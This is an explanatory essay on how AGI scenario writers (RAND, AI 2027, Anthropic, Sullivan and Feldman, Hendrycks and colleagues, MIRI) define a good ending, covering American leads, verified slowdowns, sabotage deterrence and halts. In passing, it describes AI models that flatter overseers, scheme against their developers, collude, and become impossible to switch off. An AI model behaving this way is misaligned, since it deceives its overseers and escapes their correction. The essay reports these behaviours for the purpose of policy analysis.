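# What counts as a good ending in national-security and AI-safety scenarios of AGI

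## How a scenario's ending shows what its authors count as success

Two groups of researchers write scenarios about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. One group works on defence, intelligence and foreign policy. The other works on AI safety and worries mainly that advanced AI will escape human control or help somebody seize power. A scenario describes events step by step, and its ending is the state of the world when the description stops. Some endings look good and others bad, but authors often don't state their success condition, meaning what must be true of an ending for them to count it as good.

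An American lead at the end of a scenario is little evidence that its authors wanted that outcome. "The New '90s" is one of eight scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND, an American non-profit that does research for policymakers. In it, US companies build AGI in close partnership with their government, rivals trail by more than a year, and the United States decides who gets access and how to distribute the benefits. Pavel and colleagues neither predict nor recommend this scenario. The "slowdown" ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a safety scenario published in April 2025, also leaves the United States ahead, with an AI strong enough to strike a favourable bargain with China's. The AI Futures Project warns in a box in the text that it does not recommend this ending or endorse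 many of the choices that lead to it.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and some set a lower bar than "any intellectual task". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each give their own definition; most describe a system that does a broad range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The definition affects policy advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises that asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who believed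 that AGI gives an advantage to whoever moves first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Developers measure its use in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The AI Futures Project estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. Compute matters to strategists because it is physical. Pavel and colleagues note that export controls on chips could do much to determine whether few or many actors have the computing power for AGI.

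An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project measures this with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI help yields what a week and a half would yield without it, so in general a multiplier of *m* squeezes *t* days of ordinary research into *t*/*m* days. At a multiplier of 100, five years of work takes a little over 18 days, though diminishing returns also arrive a hundred times sooner. The figure covers only better algorithms, which the authors take to be about half of AI progress, with growth in compute supplying the rest. In the scenario it climbs from 1.5 in early 2026 to 2,000 at superintelligence. This arithmetic explains why so many plots turn on small leads: at a multiplier of 100, a developer does more than sixteen years' worth of ordinary algorithmic research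 in two months, if returns hold up. (Pavel and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more broadly, for innovation that accelerates across many fields.)

Alignment is the work of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what the people responsible for it intend. In *AI 2027*, the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, writes down its intentions and trains its models to follow them, but it cannot look inside a model to check that the training worked. The scenario distinguishes two kinds of failure. One of OpenBrain's models flatters its overseers and subtly distorts the truth, but has no larger plan. Its successor understands that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them, which the AI Futures Project calls being "adversarially misaligned".

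In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals of their own gain control that humans cannot take back. Both groups have written this ending. In Pavel and colleagues' version, "The AGI Coup", the AIs become so essential to society that people who notice them misbehaving can no longer switch them off. Pavel and colleagues refer readers to *AI 2027* for a more detailed example of how AIs might collude.

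### Who writes the scenarios, and for whom

RAND's main work in this area is aimed at American officials. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes an initiative that RAND began in December 2023 on how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. The stated task of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* is to help decisionmakers prepare. A month before the initiative began, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sorted four futures by who controls AI development: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations, or a consortium of many governments and firms. CNAS also addresses its recommendations to US policymakers. Texts written for these readers tend to start with what happens to American power.

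The AI Futures Project is a small research group whose members came from AI companies, forecasting and safety research. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, for a general audience. Rodriguez and Cox wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that millions of people had read it, including US vice-president JD Vance.

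National-security and AI-safety writers overlap a good deal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a security text, was written by the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, ranks first on the leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the scenario's notes. The scenario also uses RAND's scale of security levels to describe how well OpenBrain protects its models from theft. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety, which is also one of the main lessons Kokotajlo and his co-authors draw from *AI 2027*. RAND's initiative has received gifts made or recommended by Jaan Tallinn and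 Open Philanthropy, both prominent funders of AI-safety work, though RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.

Their methods also overlap. Pavel and colleagues tested their scenarios in 26 interviews, and warn that the results may lean towards technical concerns because they spoke mostly to AI experts. The AI Futures Project drew on comments from over a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, a common tool in military planning. Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contacted the *AI 2027* team while drafting its own scenarios. An author's employer is therefore a weak guide to what that author would call a good outcome, and one has to look at the endings themselves.

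### Forecasts, possibilities and recommendations

An ending gets into a text because its authors think it likely, because they think it possible and important, or because they want it.

*AI 2027* is a forecast, so its ending doesn't show what its writers would like to happen. The AI Futures Project says its goal for the scenario was "predictive accuracy" and denies that the work is a recommendation. The team wrote the story one period at a time, without aiming at any particular ending, and arrived at the "race" ending, in which a misaligned AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they hope none of it happens. Evidence can count against a forecast, and in November 2025 the team clarified that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI at publication, while its median estimates were somewhat later.

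The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is partly chosen and partly forecast. Its authors wanted a more hopeful branch, so they stipulated that humans remain in control and then asked what would most likely lead there from the same bad starting point. They found this branch harder to write. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* treats the race ending as the only realistic path and describes "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown.

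The AI Futures Project built the slowdown ending of AI 2027 in a way that implies success requires at least human control. It also endorses some of the choices in the scenario, such as slowing down rather than racing. Whether human control is enough for success remains open. The humans in control at the end are a committee of company leaders and government officials, and the AI Futures Project lists rule by such a small group among the dangers it wants readers to take away. Yet its own summary says the committee uses its power in a way that is "largely good for the world". Rodriguez and Cox judge the same events by a different standard, summarizing the scenario's two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

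Pavel and colleagues chose the RAND scenarios for the size of their impact, including some they consider improbable, and arranged them by how centralised AGI development is and whose power it increases. They state that the scenarios are not predictions and that they offer no specific policy recommendations. They hope to inform policies for achieving "desired results", but the report does not fully set out what those results are. Readers can guess at the standard from the layout, which has a column for futures that raise American power relative to its position before AGI, and from passing remarks, such as the description of one scenario as positive "from a U.S. perspective". But the column only classifies scenarios, so it would be a mistake to quote "The New '90s" as the future that RAND wants.

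When a scenario lacks a clear standard of success, its policy advice does not necessarily supply one. CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, without taking a position on whether that will happen. It makes nine recommendations, including that the United States open diplomatic channels on AI with China and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Both steps would fit several quite different endings. CNAS expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in tension, and it advises policymakers to manage that tension rather than try to resolve it.

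In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario describes what the team thinks should happen and considers plausible enough to aim for. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the team recommending an international deal, with a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes the scenario as a wish list and a positive vision.

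Plan A is the only one of these scenarios whose authors chose the ending because it was good, so only its ending can be read directly as their condition for success. But the announcement presents Plan A as the "least bad plan" its authors know of, so the ending reflects what they think is achievable as well as what they value. Some of its features are also means to other goals. A ten-year delay is presumably valuable because of what happens during it, and someone who thought alignment was easy could share the authors' values and see no need to wait.

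### Six questions to put to an ending

"The US is ahead" leaves out most of what a reader would want to know before calling an ending good. The questions below are about the state of the world when the story stops, not whether the authors approve of it, so they apply to forecasts and possibilities as well as recommendations.

1. Who sets the terms? In "The New '90s" it is the US government. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* it is the committee, a much smaller group, which had chosen the slowdown by six votes to four.

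2. Who can enforce them? A state that controls the supply of chips can withhold them from a rival, while parties to a treaty must be able to detect cheating. In one RAND scenario the US and China sign a treaty to restrict AGI and both evade it, with verification too patchy to settle anyone's suspicions.

3. Who can overrule the AI? In "The AGI Coup" nobody can. "The New '90s" assumes that alignment has succeeded, which removes the problem by stipulation.

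4. Which governments survive? A state can lose a war, or it can keep its flag and lose its authority. Pavel and colleagues have to assume, for "The New '90s", that AGI at least does not undermine the legitimacy of the state. In the slowdown ending the US makes its bargain with China's AI, which is misaligned and so pursues goals other than those its makers intended.

5. How are the gains divided? Growth alone does not answer this. The slowdown ending has rapid growth and a public release of the AI, but both depend on the goodwill of the committee.

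6. Can the outcome be reversed? Rodriguez and Cox single out reversibility as an aim of Plan A's cautious decade. A prosperous ending may still be permanent: the AI Futures Project warns that rulers with fully loyal superintelligent AIs could stay in power without heeding the law, the public or their former allies.

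## Lasting American or allied advantage as the good ending

Many people who write about AI for American policymakers think the story ends well if the United States, alone or with its allies, has the most capable AI and its rivals cannot catch up. They judge an ending by who is ahead and by how much. Most of them want the lead as a means to safety, prosperity or protection from authoritarian rule, and they doubt that a country in second place can secure any of these.

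### The case for staying ahead

The case begins with the claim that somebody will have the most capable AI, so the only open question is who. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives a full version of this case. It argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for the technology. China is the only other country with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI, so in practice the alternative to an American lead is a lead for the Chinese Communist Party.

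On this view, a democracy is the safest holder of a lasting AI advantage because AI could strengthen a dictator's rule. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach. Anthropic expects powerful AI to remove that limit and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Pavel and colleagues add that a loyal, truthful AGI would also benefit autocrats because it would not just tell them what they want to hear, as their subordinates tend to do.

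Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. By its count, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, that used a common technique for getting around safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

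A lead also gives defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but it illustrates how a lead of a few months could favour defenders.

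The last argument for an American lead is that it brings bargaining power. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks will go best when the United States is far ahead, because Washington will then have something it can offer or withhold.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much the same case two years earlier in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage, and that democracies needed a healthy lead partly so they could use some of it to work on safety. Pavel and colleagues name him among earlier writers of detailed AGI scenarios.

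A country that builds AGI first may not gain a lasting advantage from it. CNAS argues that the country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence, and might not always be able to do so at a reasonable cost compared with other ways of getting them. Pavel and colleagues also call it unclear whether technical leadership brings geopolitical advantage, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits, though they add that a follower without enough compute might never catch up. The claim that a democracy is the safest holder of AGI also depends on elected officials actually controlling it. Experts whom Pavel and colleagues interviewed worried that concentrating power in a few states or corporations could threaten democracy.

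### Eight scenarios, unranked

Pavel and colleagues built their scenarios from two axes. One is how many actors develop AGI, from a single country or small coalition to a large crowd. Expensive compute and strict export controls tend to keep that number low, while cheap training methods and open sharing tend to raise it. The other axis is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The axes affect each other, since governments' choices also help determine how many actors can build AGI.

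| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies and laboratories in the US, Europe, China and Japan | The US and its allies | China, Russia and others without access to chips and other inputs |
| 2. Cold War 2 | The US and China, about equally | China, which draws level | The US, which no longer has a clear edge |
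| 3. The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | Companies, criminals and political radicals with new capabilities | States, including the US and its rivals |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | The US and China, slowly and in breach of a treaty | No clear winner | Both powers, which forgo some benefits and stay suspicious |
| 5. The New '90s | US companies, with the government in control | The US | Its rivals; everyone else depends on the US for access |
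| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | China | China and other authoritarian governments | The US and its allies; dissidents under surveillance |
| 7. The AGI Coup | A few rich companies | The AIs | All governments and most of humanity |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US is ahead when a crisis begins | No clear winner | The US and China, with Taiwan as a likely flashpoint |

The United States has its largest lead in "The New '90s". In that scenario AI favours attackers, because it finds weaknesses in software much more easily than it fixes them. The US government therefore decides against letting AGI spread and takes direct control of its development. Rivals are years behind in putting AGI to use. For this to happen, the United States must rely far less on other countries for its AI than in Pavel and colleagues' other scenarios, and its adversaries must be too weak to challenge it. Pavel and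 colleagues compare this lead with America's after the Second World War and the Cold War, and with Britain's early in the industrial revolution, which did not last. They admit that these analogies are fairly weak.

Pavel and colleagues place "Cold War 2" under the heading of adversaries gaining power, although neither side wins. The United States and China have roughly equal AGI, and America has lost its clear economic and military edge. Parity is therefore an American loss when compared with the two countries' positions before AGI. Pavel and colleagues also give reasons to fear parity that don't depend on which country is ahead. Autonomous drones, ships and submarines operate around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where a miscalculation could start a war, and the two governments hardly coordinate on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest more openness about AGI development and informal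 talks between experts outside government.

Pavel and colleagues considered an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense. They included it in the first two columns, reasoning that such gains usually favour one side. Their grid therefore has no place for an ending in which both powers do well and neither cares much who did better.

"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident in which AI damages critical infrastructure. Governments respond with a treaty that restricts AGI and opens data centres to international monitors. The American and Chinese governments both cheat, but the treaty still slows them down and keeps AGI away from unaccountable groups. Pavel and colleagues compare the two powers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated.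 The arrangement is stable for now but always close to mutual destruction. The only other scenario in the column where development stops is "Mushroom Cloud Computing", which RAND labels "war", so none of the eight scenarios contains a halt that both sides agree to and keep.

Pavel and colleagues do not rank the eight scenarios. They report that the experts they interviewed disliked thinking of AGI as something the United States would simply win or lose. They come closest to a ranking in their conclusion, where they describe investment in American AI leadership as a foundational strategy across "multiple favorable scenarios". They don't say which scenarios are favourable, but the two in which AGI strengthens the United States are the obvious candidates.

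Pavel and colleagues showed interviewees draft scenarios that classified futures as wins or losses for governance. Dominance by one country or alliance counted as a loss, and a halt to AGI counted as a win. The published report instead lists American dominance among the American gains and replaces the halt with a treaty that both sides evade. Pavel and colleagues say they revised the scenarios after the interviews and further reading, but they don't explain this change. They also asked each interviewee which future was most preferable, but they published themes from the interviews without a count of the answers, leaving readers to rank the futures themselves.

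"Mushroom Cloud Computing" is relevant to anyone who prefers "The New '90s" because the two scenarios start in a similar way. In both, the United States pulls ahead while export controls keep advanced chips from China. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", Chinese leaders conclude that they are about to fall behind for good. Pavel and colleagues compare them with the Japanese government of 1941, which chose war with the United States over a decline it thought certain. China might threaten Taiwan, and the conflict could spread. Pavel and colleagues stress that China's leaders would be acting on their beliefs about AGI, even if those beliefs were wrong. They also note that China has reasons for caution that Japan lacked, because it has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade.

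### America ahead, or level, in 2028

Anthropic is much more direct about which future it wants. It describes two scenarios set in 2028, and expects AI to be capable enough by then to transform economies and armies. The scenarios differ in what American policymakers do now.

In Anthropic's good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the gap is growing. Democracies use the lead to set rules and norms for AI, American cyber defences improve, and the size of the lead deters aggression. Other countries build their economies on American AI, while Chinese companies sell only to a small group of autocracies. The lead also attracts allies and scientists, who help extend it. Anthropic expects all this to give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade, strategic competition and AI governance.

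In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in raw capability. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and its companies sell cheap, adequate systems around the world. Chinese hackers have also penetrated further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Anthropic considers this ending bad because the American lead is too short to matter.

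Anthropic bases its hope of a longer lead on computing power. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much of it as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and training their models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. It therefore asks the US government to enforce export controls more strictly, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad.

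The value of a 12-to-24-month lead depends on the speed of research. At the 100-fold multiplier that the AI Futures Project uses for part of its intelligence explosion, a one-year lead would amount to a century of ordinary algorithmic research, if returns held up. Anthropic expects AI to speed up the development of its own successors, so its good ending could put the United States much further ahead than 12 to 24 months of ordinary research would. Yet Anthropic describes a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line, and its good scenario stops in 2028 with the gap still widening.

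All three of Anthropic's requests would also be good for its business. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a ban on distillation protects its models from imitators, and an export drive finds it customers. In Anthropic's good ending, a handful of American laboratories lead the world and Chinese firms have lost most of the global market. Anthropic argues for this in terms of security and democracy and does not discuss its own stake. A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and outsiders can check the claims about chip production. But they can't check in the same way the prediction that American companies and officials would use a large lead well, so readers should be most careful about taking an interested party's word on that.

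### Eight worlds and a stated definition of success

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) sort possible futures by the challenges they would pose for American strategy. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who built AI systems for the US government. Before describing any futures, they define success as the United States using AI to strengthen national security, widely shared prosperity, and democratic values at home and among its allies. They add that AI can extend American advantages over China.

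They then ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or level off for a long time, very strong at some tasks and weak at others? Are breakthroughs easy to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate and sell cheaply? Each question has two answers, which makes eight possible worlds.

The United States would have a clear lead if superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is not racing. Sullivan and Feldman think the problem would then be how to use that lead. Other countries would be uneasy about so much concentrated power, and Washington would have to earn their trust, as it did after 1945 but in harder conditions. With no rival close behind, the United States could slow its own frontier work until safety caught up. They doubt this situation would last, because China would probably start racing as soon as the United States reached superintelligence.

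If China is already racing, the contest looks more like an arms race. Sullivan and Feldman say the United States might have to consider an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, along with the tightest export controls it could enforce. They also discuss an agreement with China to limit development while safety work catches up, but expect it to be fragile, since each side would distrust the other and gain by breaking the deal. If the United States got to superintelligence first, it might have a short time to decide whether to stop everyone else from getting there. Sullivan and Feldman don't say what they would do.

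In the four worlds where copying is easy, a lead at the frontier does not last long. With superintelligence, the United States has at best a brief advantage, and if China is racing too, the priority becomes protecting the country against dangerous AI held by many actors. Sullivan and Feldman think a deal between Washington and Beijing might be easier to reach in that case, because both would fear rogue states and terrorists. Without superintelligence, the contest is mostly over whose systems other countries use. They think policy can make copying only slightly harder. So in half of their worlds, lasting advantage has to mean something other than having the best model, such as supplying the chips, data centres and software that other economies run on.

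Sullivan and Feldman define success, so a reader can test their policies against that definition, which is difficult to do with the RAND scenarios. However, their three questions don't include whether superintelligence turns out beneficial or dangerous, an omission that matters to readers worried about misaligned takeover. They treat loss of control as a risk to manage in several worlds, and suggest adding the question to the grid if superintelligence comes within reach.

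### Who has to stay ahead, for how long, and what happens to the losers

"American leadership" covers at least three different endings, and people who agree on the phrase can disagree about what should follow it.

"The New '90s" ends with American primacy. Some of the experts whom Pavel and colleagues interviewed wanted the United States and a group of trusted partners to keep a permanent lead in AI. The lead would have to last indefinitely, because the losing countries have agreed to nothing and could reopen the contest at any time with a stolen model or a new kind of chip. Pavel and colleagues say only that these countries can no longer challenge the United States and that Washington hands out access and benefits selectively. They don't say whether the Chinese government survives or whether Chinese citizens get the new medicines. Countries friendly to the United States would also depend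 on decisions made in Washington, though it would presumably treat them better.

A coalition of democracies can set the rules only while it stays ahead and stays together. The United States can't on its own deny chips to China, because companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make essential parts of the supply chain. In the coalition scenario of Pavel and colleagues, American and European regulators agree on common rules, and defences against AI keep up with attacks, so the allies can let the technology spread among themselves. Pavel and colleagues warn that conflicting interests could break up such an alliance. Signs of strain had appeared by mid-2025, when The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* described Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants in American export controls and still resisting some of the terms.

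In this version, China, Russia and other governments outside the coalition fall further behind in wealth and military strength. Anthropic, whose good ending also belongs here, says it has no quarrel with the Chinese people but doesn't specify what they would receive. Allies do better than they would under American primacy, but how much say they get is less certain. All the leading laboratories in Anthropic's good scenario are American, and Pavel and colleagues' coalition scenario ends with the United States as the global leader. For an ally that supplies machinery and customers but has no frontier laboratory, a coalition may differ little from American primacy.

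The shortest lead is one that has to last only until the rivals have signed an agreement and there is some way of checking compliance. The Cairo Review quotes supporters of export controls who hope to isolate adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". In this version the rivals keep their governments and share in the benefits, on terms they had little part in writing.

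Some people regard the lead as a means to an agreement, and the agreement as the good ending. The lead has to be large enough for the rival to prefer a deal to catching up, but a rival who expects to lose everything may attack instead, as in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". The leader must also convince the rival that it will stop or share after the deal is signed, when it has least need to do either. Anthropic comes close to this position because it wants to use the American lead to obtain Beijing's cooperation, but its scenario doesn't include an agreement.

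### Whether the race removes the safeguards

The most common objection to all three versions is that the effort to get ahead makes AI more dangerous for everybody, including the winner. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes this objection on national-security grounds in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race, because each extra month of speed protects it better than oversight would. He thinks this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation considerably, and that speed without safeguards leaves the country safer overall.

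Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the idea of a lasting lead, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He answers the claim that rules are a heavy burden by arguing that clear ones reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. And he thinks deregulation makes countries less safe, first by removing protections against cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then by making biological weapons easier to develop, and finally by encouraging states to deploy AGI that they cannot control.

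Abiri's examples show that politicians use this argument. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should beat China by innovating faster, without imposing European-style rules on its developers. President Trump withdrew his predecessor's order on AI safeguards on the grounds that it threatened American technological leadership. Abiri finds a milder version in Beijing, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and content controls. If each government relaxes its rules because the other might, both end up with fewer safeguards and neither gains a lead.

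The Cairo Review essay focuses more on how the race affects relations between states. Safety rules can't be global without China, and the essay argues that American efforts to hold China back have blocked progress towards them. It argues that the danger will grow as AGI approaches, because neither government will know how close the other is. Either might consider attacking the other's data centres, and Beijing might move against Taiwan, whose factories make the most advanced AI chips. The essay also cites a 2017 warning by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

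Some security analysts partly agree. The RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race for an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage poses serious risks to the United States itself. It favors making the country resilient enough to deter conflict over AI instead.

Anthropic replies that safeguards suffer when the race is close. If Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will rush to release products without proper testing, and governments will be afraid to regulate. A long lead gives the winning side room to be careful. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan describes the Biden administration's policy as to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep competition from turning into conflict. Diplomacy has continued,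 and CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

This partly answers the objection. A government can restrict chip exports and regulate its own companies at the same time, and none of the three policies in Anthropic's paper requires weaker safety rules at home. Anthropic and Abiri also disagree less than it seems about how long a lead can last. Anthropic puts American systems only "several months" ahead in 2026 and agrees that Chinese laboratories have copied a great deal. Unlike Abiri, it believes better enforcement could extend that lead to one or two years.

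But companies have room to be careful only once the lead is long. Until then, by Anthropic's own reasoning, they are in the kind of close race that weakens safeguards, and the policy asks them to keep racing. A lead over China also doesn't slow the competition among American companies, several of which still share the frontier in Anthropic's good scenario. Sullivan and Feldman say that a United States with no close rival could "more comfortably" hold back until safety caught up, but someone in Washington would still have to decide to do so, against the wishes of any company that expected to take the lead next.

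## Restraint that rivals can verify as the good ending

Even if the US government used a long lead to hold back, the Chinese government would have little way of knowing. Some authors therefore want an ending in which nobody wins the race. In their designs, each side stays away from superintelligence, or approaches it slowly, because it can check that the other is doing the same. Deterrence can work without any agreement between the governments, while a halt requires them to agree on a ban, and a verified slowdown requires them to manage AI development together for a decade.

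### A standoff backed by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country that is behind in AI has good reason to wreck a rival's bid for dominance before it finishes. If the leading country loses control of its AI, everybody is in danger. If it keeps control, it may soon be able to find the other country's hidden missile launchers or shut down its infrastructure, which would also threaten that country's survival. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

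Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. Spies begin by reading the developer's internal messages. Insiders or hackers then corrupt the training data or the model, much as the Stuxnet computer worm covertly sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so the developer may not notice the sabotage. If covert methods fail, the state can openly attack cooling systems and power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary.

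Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to be stable because attacking a data centre is easier than defending one. No state can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one takes three to five times as long to build, costs several hundred billion dollars in total, and is exposed to sabotage during construction. A government that understands this will expect to lose any project aimed at dominance, so it has little reason to start one. The standoff can hold without a treaty as long as both sides understand their position. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

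Deterrence would also protect people from a government willing to risk losing control of AI, because under MAIM a state that finds the risk intolerable can stop another from taking it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if they thought they would otherwise lose to a rival. The researchers consider loss of control the likely result of a full-speed intelligence explosion with today's safeguards.

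Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this stability to maintain itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding against fortifying data centres. They also want each side to make clear how it would respond to a threatening project, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and they want data centres to be far from cities. The threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections, because a government that can show its data centres only serve customers has less to fear. AIs might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site is building a forbidden model, without revealing the secrets a human inspector might remember.

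Much of the criticism concerns whether anyone would carry out the threat. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* reports that critics of *Superintelligence Strategy* argue that an attack risks massive retaliation, that there may be no single event that prompts a government to act, and that states in such a race will tolerate a lot of risk. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, since each side threatens to retaliate for a launch it can see. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that might be months from becoming dangerous or might never become dangerous. Inspections would give it better evidence, but the rivals would have to agree to them, and much of MAIM's appeal is that it works without an agreement.

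Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a temporary standoff that is "not meant to persist for decades". They expect states that want more capable AI to accept verification, because it lowers the risk of sabotage, and they hope AI's benefits can then grow without destabilising the world. In the meantime, success means that nobody has a monopoly on power or has lost control of AI. Rivals still compete in most other ways. The strategy also includes strengthening economies and armed forces, and one aim given in its introduction is to keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront.

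### A halt until superintelligence is safe to build

MIRI, the safety research institute that called the slowdown in *AI 2027* wildly optimistic, wants states to stop dangerous AI work. In 2025 it described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In "Light-Touch", companies develop AI under little regulation, much as they do now. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles the world Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them. Unlike Pavel and colleagues, who left their eight scenarios unranked, MIRI favours the halt and considers the risk of catastrophe in the other three unacceptable.

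In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the AI Futures Project's estimate for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until somebody could develop superintelligence safely.

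MIRI concedes that these restrictions would deprive countries of useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets. Inspections might expose secrets, and the controls could help authoritarian rulers, though MIRI thinks the present course would help them more. The United States would also give up its technological lead. MIRI thinks the restrictions are worth that loss, whereas in Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the ending is bad because the American lead vanishes.

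Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Without verification, they argue, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They are criticising a voluntary pause, and MIRI's draft agreement answers part of the criticism because it would track chips and check how their owners use them. But inspections don't reduce military demand for these capabilities, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement doesn't yet exist.

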